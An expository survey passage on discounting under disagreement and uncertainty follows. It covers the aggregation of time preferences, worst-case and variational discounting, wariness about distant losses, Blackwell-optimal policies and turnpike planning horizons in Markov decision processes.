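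Choosing a different constant rate does not avoid this problem. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, prove that if people's time preferences differ, any way of combining them that respects unanimity and has no dictator is time-inconsistent. A compromise factor cannot work because it can override a unanimous preference. In the example of the mine with a cleanup cost, a planner who uses a factor of 0.9 opens the mine even though two people with factors of 0.75 and 0.99 both oppose it.

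The same problem arises with any two factors a and b, where a is lower. Some stream of payoffs is worth (δ − a)(b − δ) at discount factor δ, which is zero for both people but positive at every factor between theirs. Subtracting a small enough amount from the first payoff makes both people reject the stream, while a planner with a constant factor between a and b still accepts it. A planner whose factor is above b or below a disagrees with both people about some trade between one period and the next. To avoid overruling both, a planner with a constant factor must therefore use a or b, which makes the person with that factor a dictator.

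In a laboratory experiment, Jackson and Yariv also put people in the planner's position. Three quarters of them showed present bias, meaning they were less patient about immediate trade-offs than about later ones, and fewer than 2 percent were time-consistent. About a third acted as if they were adding up the others' utilities.

A planner can avoid the reversals by keeping the weights it chose at the start instead of averaging afresh each year. Feng and Ke (2018), in *Social Discounting and Intergenerational Pareto*, credit this solution to Antony Millner and Geoffrey Heal, who require only that the planner be time-consistent. In year 100, keeping the original weights is equivalent to taking a new average that gives the 1 percent rate 99.7 percent of the weight. People who discount at 7 percent then have almost no influence, even if they are as numerous as ever.

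Chambers and colleagues recover a constant factor by taking the geometric mean of the discount factors, which for rates of 1 and 7 percent gives a rate of 3.96 percent. They prove that, given some standard conditions, only a geometric mean is time-consistent. Their version of unanimity covers single dated payments but not streams, so the planner can still open a mine that nobody wants. The geometric mean of 0.75 and 0.99 is about 0.862, and at that factor the mine is worth 0.54 units.

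Feng and Ke instead ask the planner to follow any preference shared by every generation, including those not yet born. Suppose each generation contains one person, who discounts later periods by δ and gives no weight to earlier ones. A planner with a constant factor c gives period t the weight cᵗ. This equals the total of everyone's weights on period t if the first generation, at t = 0, counts once and each later generation t counts cᵗ⁻¹(c − δ) times. The later generations count positively only if c is greater than δ, so the planner must be more patient than the people it represents. If people within a generation differ in their discount factors but share a utility function, then over a finite horizon the planner need only be more patient than the least patient of them. If their utility functions also differ, as they generally will, and the horizon is long enough, the planner must be more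 patient than the most patient. On this account, a planner who wants a constant rate and faces people with rates from 1 to 7 percent should discount at less than 1 percent.

### Taking the worst case

A cautious planner might prefer to assume that whichever discount factor is least favorable to a stream is the right one. The worst-case rule values a stream at the lowest value of

(1 − δ)(x₀ + δx₁ + δ²x₂ + …)

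over all factors in D. Without the multiplication by 1 − δ, the lowest factor would give the lowest value to every stream of gains.

Rearranging the sum shows which factor is least favorable. It equals

x₀ + δ(x₁ − x₀) + δ²(x₂ − x₁) + …,

the starting level plus the discounted value of every later change. If the stream only ever rises, each change is positive, and the lowest factor in D gives the lowest value. If it only ever falls, the highest factor does. The agent is therefore impatient about improvements and patient about deterioration.

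| Valuation | 0 for 100 years, then 1 forever | 1 for 100 years, then 0 forever |
|---|---|---|
| 7% alone | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| 1% alone | 0.370 | 0.630 |
| Average of the two (rescaled) | 0.185 | 0.815 |
| Worst case, 1% to 7% | 0.001 | 0.630 |

The two streams in the table add up to a constant stream of 1, and their values add up to 1 both at any single discount rate and under averaging. Under the worst-case rule, their values add up to only 0.631 because the agent uses a different discount factor for each stream.

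Chambers and Echenique also characterize the worst-case rule. It satisfies the continuity, compensation and continuity-at-infinity conditions they impose on unanimity preferences, and getting more in every period never makes a stream worse. Multiplying two streams by the same positive number doesn't change their order, and neither does adding the same constant to every period of both. Averaging meets a stronger condition, that adding any common stream to both preserves their order. The worst-case rule replaces this with a preference for smoothing: if two streams are each at least as good as a third, so is any mixture of them. Chambers and Echenique also weaken stationarity so that it applies only to comparisons with a constant stream. If a policymaker would switch from a constant baseline to x today, she must also be willing to keep the baseline for some periods and then switch to x.

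Chambers and Echenique's proof treats the weights (1 − δ)δᵗ, which add up to 1, as a belief about when the world will end. Decision theorists already knew that a cautious agent with the other properties evaluates each stream using whichever belief in some set gives it the lowest value. The weakened stationarity condition then implies that the extreme beliefs in this set do not change when one learns that the world has survived until some date. Only beliefs with a constant risk of the world ending in each period remain unchanged in this way, and those correspond to constant discount factors.

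The rule can make the value of a later payment depend on what else the agent receives. Chambers and Echenique give an example in which D contains only 1/5 and 4/5, and the agent chooses between 1 unit in period 1 and 2 units in period 2. The agent prefers the earlier payment, because 1/5 is the less favorable factor for the later one. But if the agent also receives 5 units in period 0 either way, both streams start high and then fall, so 4/5 is the less favorable factor for both, and the agent prefers the later payment.

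This matters for long-term policy. Suppose D covers rates from 1 to 7 percent and the agent expects to receive nothing for 50 years and 10 units a year from then on. It evaluates small changes to this stream at 7 percent, so it will give up 1 unit now only for more than 868 units in a century. If it instead expects 10 units a year for 50 years and nothing afterwards, it evaluates small changes at 1 percent and will give up 1 unit now for anything above 2.7 units in a century. Likewise, a worst-case planner that considers both Nordhaus's rate and Stern's would use Nordhaus's if it expects steady progress and Stern's if it expects steady decline.

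If the highest factor b in D is below 1, distant gains and losses both become negligible eventually. A change from period n onward alters the rescaled value at any factor in D, and therefore the lowest of these values, by at most Mbⁿ. But the agent stops giving weight to gains much sooner than to losses. With rates from 1 to 7 percent, it prefers a stream that rises permanently from 0 to 1 over a constant 0.5 only if the rise comes by year 10. It prefers a stream that drops permanently from 1 to 0 over a constant 0.5 only if the drop comes in year 70 or later.

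### Distant gains and distant losses

If D contains factors arbitrarily close to 1, for example every factor from 0.5 up to but not including 1, there may be no lowest value, so the agent uses the greatest lower bound of the values instead. This agent still comes to neglect distant gains, but it never stops caring about permanent losses.

Consider a stream that is worth 1 now, 0 in periods 1 to 99, and 1 in every period from 100 onward. Its rescaled value is

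(1 − δ) + δ¹⁰⁰.

The stream's value is 0.5 at δ = 0.5 and 0.99 at δ = 0.9999, so neither a very impatient nor a very patient agent rates it badly. But an agent with δ ≈ 0.955 is patient enough that the first period counts for little, and impatient enough that the gain a hundred periods away counts for even less. The value there is about 0.055, the lowest for any discount factor, and this is the stream's score. The score falls to about 0.008 if the gain starts in period 1,000, and to about 0.001 if it starts in period 10,000. A worst-case agent therefore prefers a constant 0.1 to any of these streams, although each of them gives 1 unit in all but finitely many periods.

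The same reasoning works for any stream y, because some factor in D gives y a value very close to its score. This factor is below 1, so a sufficiently late improvement adds almost nothing to that value, and the improved stream's score cannot exceed its value at the same factor. The agent is therefore weakly and strongly myopic, even though D reaches up to 1 and a unanimity agent with the same set would not be.

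A loss, by contrast, can determine the score however late it comes. A constant stream of 1 has a score of 1. If the stream drops to 0 from period n onward, its rescaled value is 1 − δⁿ, which approaches 0 as δ approaches 1, so its score is 0 for every n. The agent therefore prefers a constant 0.5 to a stream of 1 that drops permanently to 0, even if the drop comes after a billion periods. If a stream has a long-run average, its rescaled value approaches that average as δ approaches 1, so the agent never values the stream above its average.

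The definitions of weak and strong myopia leave out this concern because they cover late improvements to the worse option but not late losses to the better one.

Araujo, Novinski and Páscoa (2011), in *General equilibrium, wariness and efficient bubbles*, call consumers wary if they overlook remote gains but not remote losses. Their preprint *General Equilibrium, Wariness and Bubbles* gives a formal definition for streams that are never negative. A consumer is wary at x if she strictly prefers some y to x but, for every n, finds x at least as good as y with everything after period n replaced by 0. The worst-case agent above meets this definition, with a constant 0.5 as x and a constant 1 as y.

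Their main example is a consumer who values a stream at its discounted sum of utility plus β times the lowest utility she ever receives. This is also a worst case over lists of weights, though not lists of the form 1, δ, δ², …. Each list adds to the ordinary discount weights an extra total weight of β, which can go to any period. The worst case puts this extra weight on the worst periods. With a factor of 0.9, linear utility and β = 5, a constant 1 is worth 10 + 5 = 15 and a constant 0.8 is worth 12. If the stream of 1 drops to 0 at any date, it is worth less than 10. A late gain does not raise the lowest utility and adds very little to the discounted sum.

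This consumer loses all of β if a single period is 0, however remote that period is. The agent with factors from 0.5 up to 1 is less sensitive. A constant stream of 1 with a single 0 in period 100 still scores about 0.996, and the loss shrinks the later the 0 comes. Only a lasting loss can matter no matter how late it begins. Araujo, Gama and colleagues describe an intermediate case in *Endogenous discounting, wariness, and efficient capital taxation* (2019), where the consumer worries about the lowest average utility up to any date. They interpret this as a dislike of falling living standards.

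They also show that the asymmetry is general. An agent that takes the worst case over any set of discount sequences, each with a finite sum, neglects distant gains but may or may not neglect distant losses. It places no weight on the infinitely remote future if the sequences lose their weight uniformly, meaning that for any threshold above zero, there is a single date after which every sequence has less than that much total weight left. For constant factors, the rescaled weights from period n onward add up to δⁿ. If D has a highest factor b below 1, this sum is at most bⁿ, so such a date exists. If D contains factors arbitrarily close to 1, the condition fails, because whatever the date, some factor in D has almost all of its weight left after it.

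Chambers and Echenique's axioms rule out this case. Under one of them, continuity at infinity, if a constant stream of 0.5 is at least as good as every stream that starts at 1 and later drops permanently to 0, it must also be at least as good as a constant stream of 1. The agent with discount factors up to 1 meets the condition but still prefers the constant 1. Whether this counts against the agent or the axiom depends on whether a permanent catastrophe in the very distant future should be able to outweigh any number of good years before it.

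In the models of Araujo and colleagues, wary consumers want to hold assets indefinitely as insurance against remote losses, which can push an asset's price above the discounted value of its payments.

A less pessimistic agent could mix the best and worst values of a stream. Drugeon and Ha-Huy (2022) axiomatise such rules in *An α−MaxMin Axiomatisation of Temporally-Biased Multiple Discounts*. Suppose the discount factors range from 0.5 up to 1 and the agent weights the two values equally. If it otherwise gets nothing, a permanent gain of 1 unit is worth at least 0.5 to it, however late the gain begins, because the gain's best value is always 1. The agent prefers a constant 0.4 to a constant 0, but once the gain is added to the 0, it prefers that stream to the 0.4 however long the gain is delayed, so it is no longer weakly myopic. The worst-case agent's neglect of distant gains therefore comes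 from its pessimism as much as from its discount factors.

### Weighting factors by plausibility

Under the worst-case rule, a discount factor either belongs to D and can decide the value of a stream on its own, or it has no influence. A planner may find 1 percent possible but less plausible than 7 percent. Dong-Xuan and Bich (2024), in *Dynamic choices, temporal invariance and variational discounting*, allow for this by giving each factor a cost c(δ), which is higher for less plausible factors. The value of a stream is the lowest value of

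(1 − δ)(x₀ + δx₁ + δ²x₂ + …) + c(δ)

over all factors from 0 up to but not including 1. The lowest cost is zero. A factor with a cost of 0.1 determines the value of a stream only if it makes the stream look worse by more than 0.1 than the factors with no cost do. If every cost is either zero or infinite, this is the worst-case rule, and if only one factor has a finite cost, it is ordinary discounting.

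The rule rests on the axiom that if adding a project to the agent's current stream makes it no worse, adding the same project one period later must also make it no worse. Dong-Xuan and Bich prove that this condition, together with standard ones, yields variational discounting. If they also required the ranking of two streams to stay the same when both are multiplied by the same positive number, they would get the worst-case rule.

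The size of the stakes therefore affects how patient the agent is. Suppose the 7 percent rate has no penalty, the 1 percent rate has a penalty of 0.1, and all others have an infinite penalty. A stream of 1 that drops to 0 after 100 years is worth 0.999 at 7 percent and 0.630 + 0.1 = 0.730 at 1 percent, so the agent values it at the lower figure, 0.730. If the stream starts at 0.1 instead, the figures are 0.0999 and 0.163, so the agent uses the 7 percent rate and gives the loss almost no weight. The agent switches to the 1 percent rate once the initial level exceeds about 0.27. This agent nearly ignores small distant losses but not large ones, whereas a worst-case agent weighs both in proportion to their size.

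The costs can also express confidence in experts. Dong-Xuan and Bich show that an agent that accepts every comparison on which a panel of experts agrees must assign infinite cost to any discount factor that no expert recommends. A lower cost on a recommended factor means more confidence in the experts who recommend that factor.

Their main rule limits concern for the remote future by imposing a penalty that grows without bound as δ approaches 1. For streams that stay between fixed limits, factors close enough to 1 then carry too large a penalty to matter, so the agent eventually neglects distant losses as well as distant gains. The larger the possible loss, the closer to 1 the relevant factors can be, and the later the agent stops caring.

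Dong-Xuan and Bich also drop the continuity condition that imposes this limit, to accommodate people who think future utility should not be discounted. The agent can then give a finite cost to valuations that ignore what happens in any finite set of periods and do not change when a stream is delayed by one period. If one of these valuations has a cost of 0.2, a stream of 1 that drops permanently to 0 is worth at most 0.2, however late the drop. The agent again prefers a constant 0.5 to that stream, even if it considers such perfect patience less plausible than discounting.

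## Choices that stay optimal over a range of discount factors

Averaging and taking the worst case both rank every pair of streams, but to act, an agent only needs to find its best option. If one option is best for every factor in D, the agent can take it without settling how the others compare. Such a choice can be very patient, and in a large class of problems a single option is best for all factors close enough to 1. In the same problems, however, there are many ranges of discount factors over which the agent never has to plan more than a fixed number of periods ahead, which sounds much more like myopia.

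### Markov decision processes

The standard model of repeated decisions is the finite Markov decision process, which has finitely many states and actions. In each period the agent is in one state and picks an action. The state and action determine the probability of each next state and the agent's reward for that period, which serves as period utility. A policy assigns one action to each state, and the agent follows it forever. For any δ below 1, at least one policy maximizes expected discounted reward from every starting state. We call such a policy optimal for δ.

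Denis (2019), in *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, describes an agent that can either stay where it is and collect a small reward ε every period, or walk to a state H steps away and collect a large reward, here 1, every period from then on. It gets no reward during the walk. With discount factor δ, staying is worth ε/(1 − δ) and walking is worth δᴴ/(1 − δ), so the agent should walk if δᴴ > ε. If ε = 0.01, it should walk when δ is above about 0.631 for a distance of 10 steps, 0.955 for 100 steps and 0.995 for 1,000.

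Suppose D runs from 0.96 to 0.999 and the distance is 100 steps. Walking is then optimal for every factor in D, so the choice is robust. It is also farsighted, because the agent walks for 100 periods without any reward.

Walking is optimal for every discount factor in D when the distance is at most 112 steps, and staying is optimal for every factor in D when it is at least 4,603 steps. At distances in between, walking is optimal for some factors and staying for others, so no policy is optimal for all of them.

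### Why a policy stays optimal over an interval

A fixed policy's value in each state equals the reward there plus δ times the expected value of the next state. Solving these linear equations, one for each state, gives every value as a ratio of polynomials in δ, such as δ¹⁰⁰/(1 − δ). The difference between two policies' values in a given state is also a ratio of polynomials, so it is zero either for all δ or for only finitely many.

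With finitely many states and policies, there are finitely many switching points. A policy that is optimal anywhere between two neighboring switching points, or between the last one and 1, is optimal throughout that interval. So at least one policy is optimal for every discount factor sufficiently close to 1. Economists call such a policy Blackwell-optimal, after David Blackwell, who proved in 1962 that one always exists. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) gives this version of the proof.

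No fixed policy in a finite process can produce the two streams whose ranking keeps reversing as δ approaches 1, because the agent would have to count an ever-growing number of periods.

The number of intervals can be arbitrarily large. Grand-Clément and Petrik show that for any even number of chosen factors between 0 and 1, there is a process with only two policies whose optimal policy changes at exactly those factors. One policy collects 1 immediately. The other collects a sequence of gains and losses whose discounted value crosses 1 at each chosen factor. As with the mine, a policy that is optimal at both ends of D may not be optimal in between.

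The policies for the lowest and highest intervals have opposite priorities. *Properties of Turnpike Functions for Discounted Finite MDPs* (Feinberg and He, 2025) shows that for factors close enough to 0, an optimal policy maximizes the immediate reward, then breaks ties by the expected reward one period later, and so on for later periods. This is the lexicographic ranking again. The paper also shows that it applies below a bound of g/(g + G), the same form as the bound for finite sets of utility levels. Here g is the smallest gap in expected reward that decides one of these steps, and G is the difference between the largest and smallest rewards.

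A Blackwell-optimal policy first maximizes the long-run average reward. As Denis recounts, it breaks ties by the total amount by which its rewards exceed or fall short of that average, and then by a series of further criteria. Early rewards still matter because they can decide between policies with the same average. If two policies both end up earning 1 per period but one also collects an extra 5 units on the way, only that one can be Blackwell-optimal.

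In Denis's process, walking is Blackwell-optimal at every distance, since δᴴ exceeds ε for all δ close enough to 1. An agent that always uses the Blackwell criterion prefers a permanent income of 0.01 to nothing, but it would give up that income for a permanent income of 1, even one that starts a billion periods from now. It is therefore not even weakly myopic, whereas the unanimity agent with factors up to 1 only stopped ranking such options.

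### The Blackwell discount factor

Every finite process has a Blackwell-optimal policy, but how close to 1 the discount factor must be depends on the process. Grand-Clément and Petrik define the Blackwell discount factor as the lowest threshold above which the policies optimal for each discount factor are exactly the Blackwell-optimal ones. An agent that solves the problem with any factor above this threshold therefore has a policy that is optimal for every factor above it.

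This threshold can be higher than the point from which one particular Blackwell-optimal policy stays optimal. Grand-Clément and Petrik give an example with three options:

- A yields 1 unit now.
- B yields 6 units next period and loses 8 in the period after that.
- C yields 8/3 units next period and loses 16/9 in the period after that.

Option B is worth more than 1 only if δ is between 1/4 and 1/2. Option C is worth exactly 1 at δ = 3/4 and less at every other factor. So A is optimal from 1/2 upward and is the only Blackwell-optimal choice, but the Blackwell discount factor is 3/4, because an agent with that factor could also choose C. The robust choice here is the immediate reward, which even a very patient agent prefers because the other two options lead to later losses.

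Denis calls a discount factor myopic if it is too low to guarantee that a Blackwell-optimal policy is optimal. By this definition, 0.99 is not myopic when the large reward is 100 steps away but is myopic when it is 1,000 steps away. Whether a factor is myopic therefore depends on the environment, whereas Brown and Lewis's definitions apply to preferences over all bounded streams.

Grand-Clément and Petrik also give an upper bound on the Blackwell discount factor for any process whose rewards and probabilities are fractions with a common denominator. At a switching point, two policies have equal value, so δ solves a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. The number 1 is always a solution too. Different solutions of such an equation cannot be arbitrarily close together, so the largest switching point must be some minimum distance below 1.

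This minimum distance is tiny, about 10⁻¹⁵⁴ for a problem with ten states, no randomness and rewards of −1, 0 or 1. The Blackwell discount factor may actually be much further below 1, and Grand-Clément and Petrik expect that tighter bounds are possible. They also extend the result to agents that do not know the transition probabilities and judge each policy by the least favorable ones, if the uncertainty about each action is independent of the rest and has finitely many extreme cases.

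A single factor can also be high enough for every process in a finite collection, because the largest of finitely many thresholds is still below 1. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about collections of reasoning problems for language models. The argument fails for infinite collections. In Denis's process with ε = 0.01, the threshold approaches 1 as the distance grows, so no factor below 1 is high enough for every distance.

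### Sensitivity to risk

Blackwell's argument assumes that the agent cares only about the expected total of its discounted rewards. Pitera and Stettner (2026), in *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control*, consider an agent that also cares about risk. It values an uncertain total S at

(1/θ) ln E[exp(θS)],

where E denotes the expected value. A negative θ makes the agent averse to risk, a positive θ makes it seek risk, and as θ approaches 0 the formula approaches the ordinary expected value.

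With discounting, this agent's attitude to risk changes over time. From period n onward its rewards are smaller by the factor δⁿ, so it behaves as if its risk parameter were θδⁿ, which is closer to 0. The best action in a given state can therefore depend on the date. A fixed policy is generally not optimal, and there are infinitely many policies that vary with the date, so the argument from a finite number of policies no longer applies.

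A weaker result still holds, which Pitera and Stettner credit to their 2024 paper with Bäuerle. They state it for processes in which every action can lead from any state to any other in one step, though weaker conditions are enough. Each period n has a threshold δₙ below 1. If the discount factor δ is above δₙ, the rule the agent uses in period n would be optimal for the risk-sensitive long-run average if the agent followed it forever.

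The threshold can differ from one period to the next, so there may be no single policy that is optimal for every discount factor δ close to 1. In an example with three states, the optimal policy uses one rule for some number of periods and then switches permanently to another. As δ approaches 1, the switch either happens immediately or moves later and later, depending on how sensitive to risk the agent is. Risk sensitivity can therefore eliminate the robustly optimal policy without making the agent shortsighted, because each period's rule still serves the long-run criterion when δ is high enough.

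### Policies that are optimal for every factor

If D contains every factor between 0 and 1, a robustly optimal policy must be optimal for even the most impatient agents. It therefore maximizes the immediate reward in every state and uses later rewards only to break ties. The policy is also optimal for the most patient agents, so although it looks myopic, it never gives up a larger future benefit that they would wait for. This is possible because immediate and later rewards don't conflict in this environment.

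Feinberg and He give an example with m states. In the first state, the agent can stay and get nothing, or enter a corridor that gives no reward for m − 1 steps and then a reward of 1 in every period. Entering the corridor is the only optimal choice for every discount factor δ between 0 and 1. Even an agent with a discount factor of 0.01 will walk through a corridor of a thousand steps, because staying would give it nothing. If staying gave any positive reward, a sufficiently impatient agent would stay.

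Whether an environment permits such a conflict depends on which states the agent can reach from which others. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, give an exact answer for environments without randomness in which rewards depend only on the state. Let s₀ be the agent's current state. For some reward function, the optimal action in s₀ changes with δ if and only if there are states s₁, s₁′ and s₂′ such that

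- the agent can move in one step from s₀ to s₁ and from s₀ to s₁′;
- it can move in one step from s₁′ to s₂′, but not from s₁ to s₂′; and
- either it cannot move in one step from s₀ to s₂′, or, once in s₁, it can neither remain there nor move in one step to s₁′.

The first two conditions mean that one of the agent's moves gives access to something that another move does not. The third ensures that the agent cannot avoid the conflict, for example by being able both to go straight to s₂′ and to stay in s₁.

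Suppose an agent chooses between two permanent jobs with fixed salaries, both starting next period. The better-paid job pays more in every period, so the agent chooses it at any discount factor δ. The agent takes the whole future into account when making this choice.

Now suppose that the second job requires a period of unpaid training. The person can then reach that job from training but not directly from s₀ or the first job, so the theorem allows a conflict. If the first job pays c per period and the second pays 1, training is worthwhile only when δ is greater than c. Turner and colleagues use an example of this form to show that no discount factor below 1 is high enough for all reward functions, because c can always lie between δ and 1.

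The theorem determines whether a conflict is possible for some reward function, not whether the agent faces one. If the first job pays nothing, training is optimal for every discount factor between 0 and 1, as in the corridor. Optimality across this whole range is therefore a strong requirement on the environment and the rewards, but it shows little about how much an agent would give up for the future if it had to choose.

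### How far ahead the agent has to plan

An agent can choose its actions by planning only a limited number of periods ahead. It finds the best plan for the next n periods, takes the first step, and repeats this from its new state. Rewards beyond those n periods do not affect the plan unless the agent assigns a value to the state in which the plan ends.

For every discount factor below 1, any best first step of a finite-horizon plan is also optimal for the infinite future if the horizon is long enough. The turnpike integer N(δ) is the smallest positive integer such that, for every horizon of N(δ) periods or more, any rule that gives a best first step in every state is also an optimal policy when the agent follows it forever. The definition covers all longer horizons because a planner's best first step can be optimal for the infinite future at one horizon but not at the next.

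Near certain discount factors, N(δ) can grow without limit. Feinberg and He call a factor irregular if it is one of two kinds:

- At a break point, the set of policies that are optimal just below the factor differs from the set that are optimal just above it.
- At a touching point, some policy is optimal at the factor itself but neither just below it nor just above it.

In the example with options A, B and C, the factors 1/4 and 1/2 are break points and 3/4 is a touching point. Every finite process has only finitely many irregular factors, and if it has any, the largest is its Blackwell discount factor.

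If D is a closed interval from a to b, with b below 1, and contains no irregular factors, then a single horizon K is long enough for every factor in D. *Uniform Turnpike Theorems for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Lewis and Paul, 2019) introduced this result, and Feinberg and He give a shorter proof. It holds for the same reason that an agent with a single factor is strongly myopic, which is that the tail eventually becomes too small to outweigh the gap.

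Because D contains no irregular factors, the same actions are optimal throughout. Each other action is worse by an amount that varies continuously with δ and never reaches zero, so the smallest of these amounts over all states, actions and factors in D is some positive number ε. Suppose that no reward is larger in size than R and that the planner assigns no value to the final state. Ignoring everything after n periods then changes the value of each action by at most Rbⁿ/(1 − b), and the difference between two actions by at most twice that. Once

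2Rbⁿ/(1 − b) < ε,

the planner cannot mistake a worse action for an optimal one at any factor in D.

As δ approaches a break point, the gap shrinks to zero and this guarantee requires longer and longer horizons. In the simplest example from Feinberg and He, the agent chooses once between two options. The first gives a reward of −1 now and 1 in every later period, and the second gives 1 now and −1 in every later period. The first option is better if δ is above 1/2, but a planner with a horizon of n periods chooses it only if 2δ − 1 > δⁿ.

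| δ | Turnpike integer |
|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | 1 |
| 0.500001 | 19 |
| 0.501 | 9 |
| 0.51 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 3 |

The integer grows without limit as δ falls toward 1/2, but it is 1 when δ is 1/2 or less. Cutting off the future removes later gains from the first option and later costs from the second, so the planner can err only by choosing the immediate reward. When δ is below 1/2, the immediate reward is the right choice.

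Feinberg and He give conditions for N(δ) to stay bounded just above an irregular factor δ*, with mirror-image conditions for factors just below it. The first condition is that, for every sufficiently long horizon, at least one of the rules that give a best first step at δ* is also an optimal policy for factors just above δ*. If this condition fails, N(δ) tends to infinity as δ falls toward δ*. The condition fails in the example because a planner with δ = 1/2 strictly prefers the immediate reward at every finite horizon, although the two options are equally good over an infinite horizon.

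The first condition is necessary for boundedness but does not guarantee it alone; together with a second condition, it does. The second condition compares any rule that is optimal just above δ* with any rule that is optimal at δ* but not just above it. Each is used for one period, followed by the same continuation, which can be made up of any rules that are optimal at δ*. In at least one state, the first rule's advantage must be increasing in δ at δ*, at a rate that stays above some positive number whatever the continuation.

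Lewis and Paul conclude that, in all but exceptional processes, the turnpike integer grows without limit near a specific set of discount factors. They warn against using a point estimate of the discount factor to decide how far ahead to plan, because the estimate might be close to one of them.

The required horizon can also grow without limit as δ approaches 1, even if the same policy is optimal throughout. Feinberg and He compare a stream that starts with 0.75 and then pays 0.5 in every period with one that alternates between 1 and 0. The alternating stream is better for every factor from 0 up to 1, but only by (1 − δ)/(4(1 + δ)). A planner with an even horizon stops just before the next payment of 1 and can wrongly choose the steady stream. The required horizon, or turnpike integer, is 29 at δ = 0.9, 527 at 0.99 and 7,597 at 0.999. No single planning horizon is therefore long enough to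 identify the better stream at every factor.

### Why a bounded horizon is not indifference

A fixed planning horizon that works for every discount factor in D must be at least as large as the largest turnpike integer among those factors. Adding factors to D can only raise that number or leave it unchanged, so robustness does not shorten the horizon.

The horizon also depends on the environment. In Denis's process with ε = 0.01 and a distance of 100 steps, a planner that assigns no value to the final state must look 102 periods ahead at δ = 0.999 and 122 at δ = 0.96. So 122 periods are enough for every discount factor from 0.96 to 0.999. An agent that never plans further ahead than this still walks the 100 steps to the larger reward, stays there forever, and gets the full benefit of an infinite future.

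If the larger reward is 200 steps away and staying yields only 0.0001, walking is still optimal for every factor in D, but the planner now needs a horizon of 211 periods. An agent that is N-blind with N = 122 would stay, because the larger reward comes too late to affect its preferences, whereas an agent that uses discounted utility would extend its planning horizon and walk.

A planner with a short horizon can still account for the whole future if it assigns suitable values to the final states. In another example from Feinberg and He, the agent can collect 1 unit in every period, or take 2 units once and then collect 0.5 in every later period. The steady income is better if δ is above 2/3. Suppose the planner looks only one period ahead but values ending that period in the first position at 1 and in the second at −0.5. It then compares 1 + δ with 2 − 0.5δ, which are also equal at δ = 2/3,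 so it makes the right choice at every discount factor.
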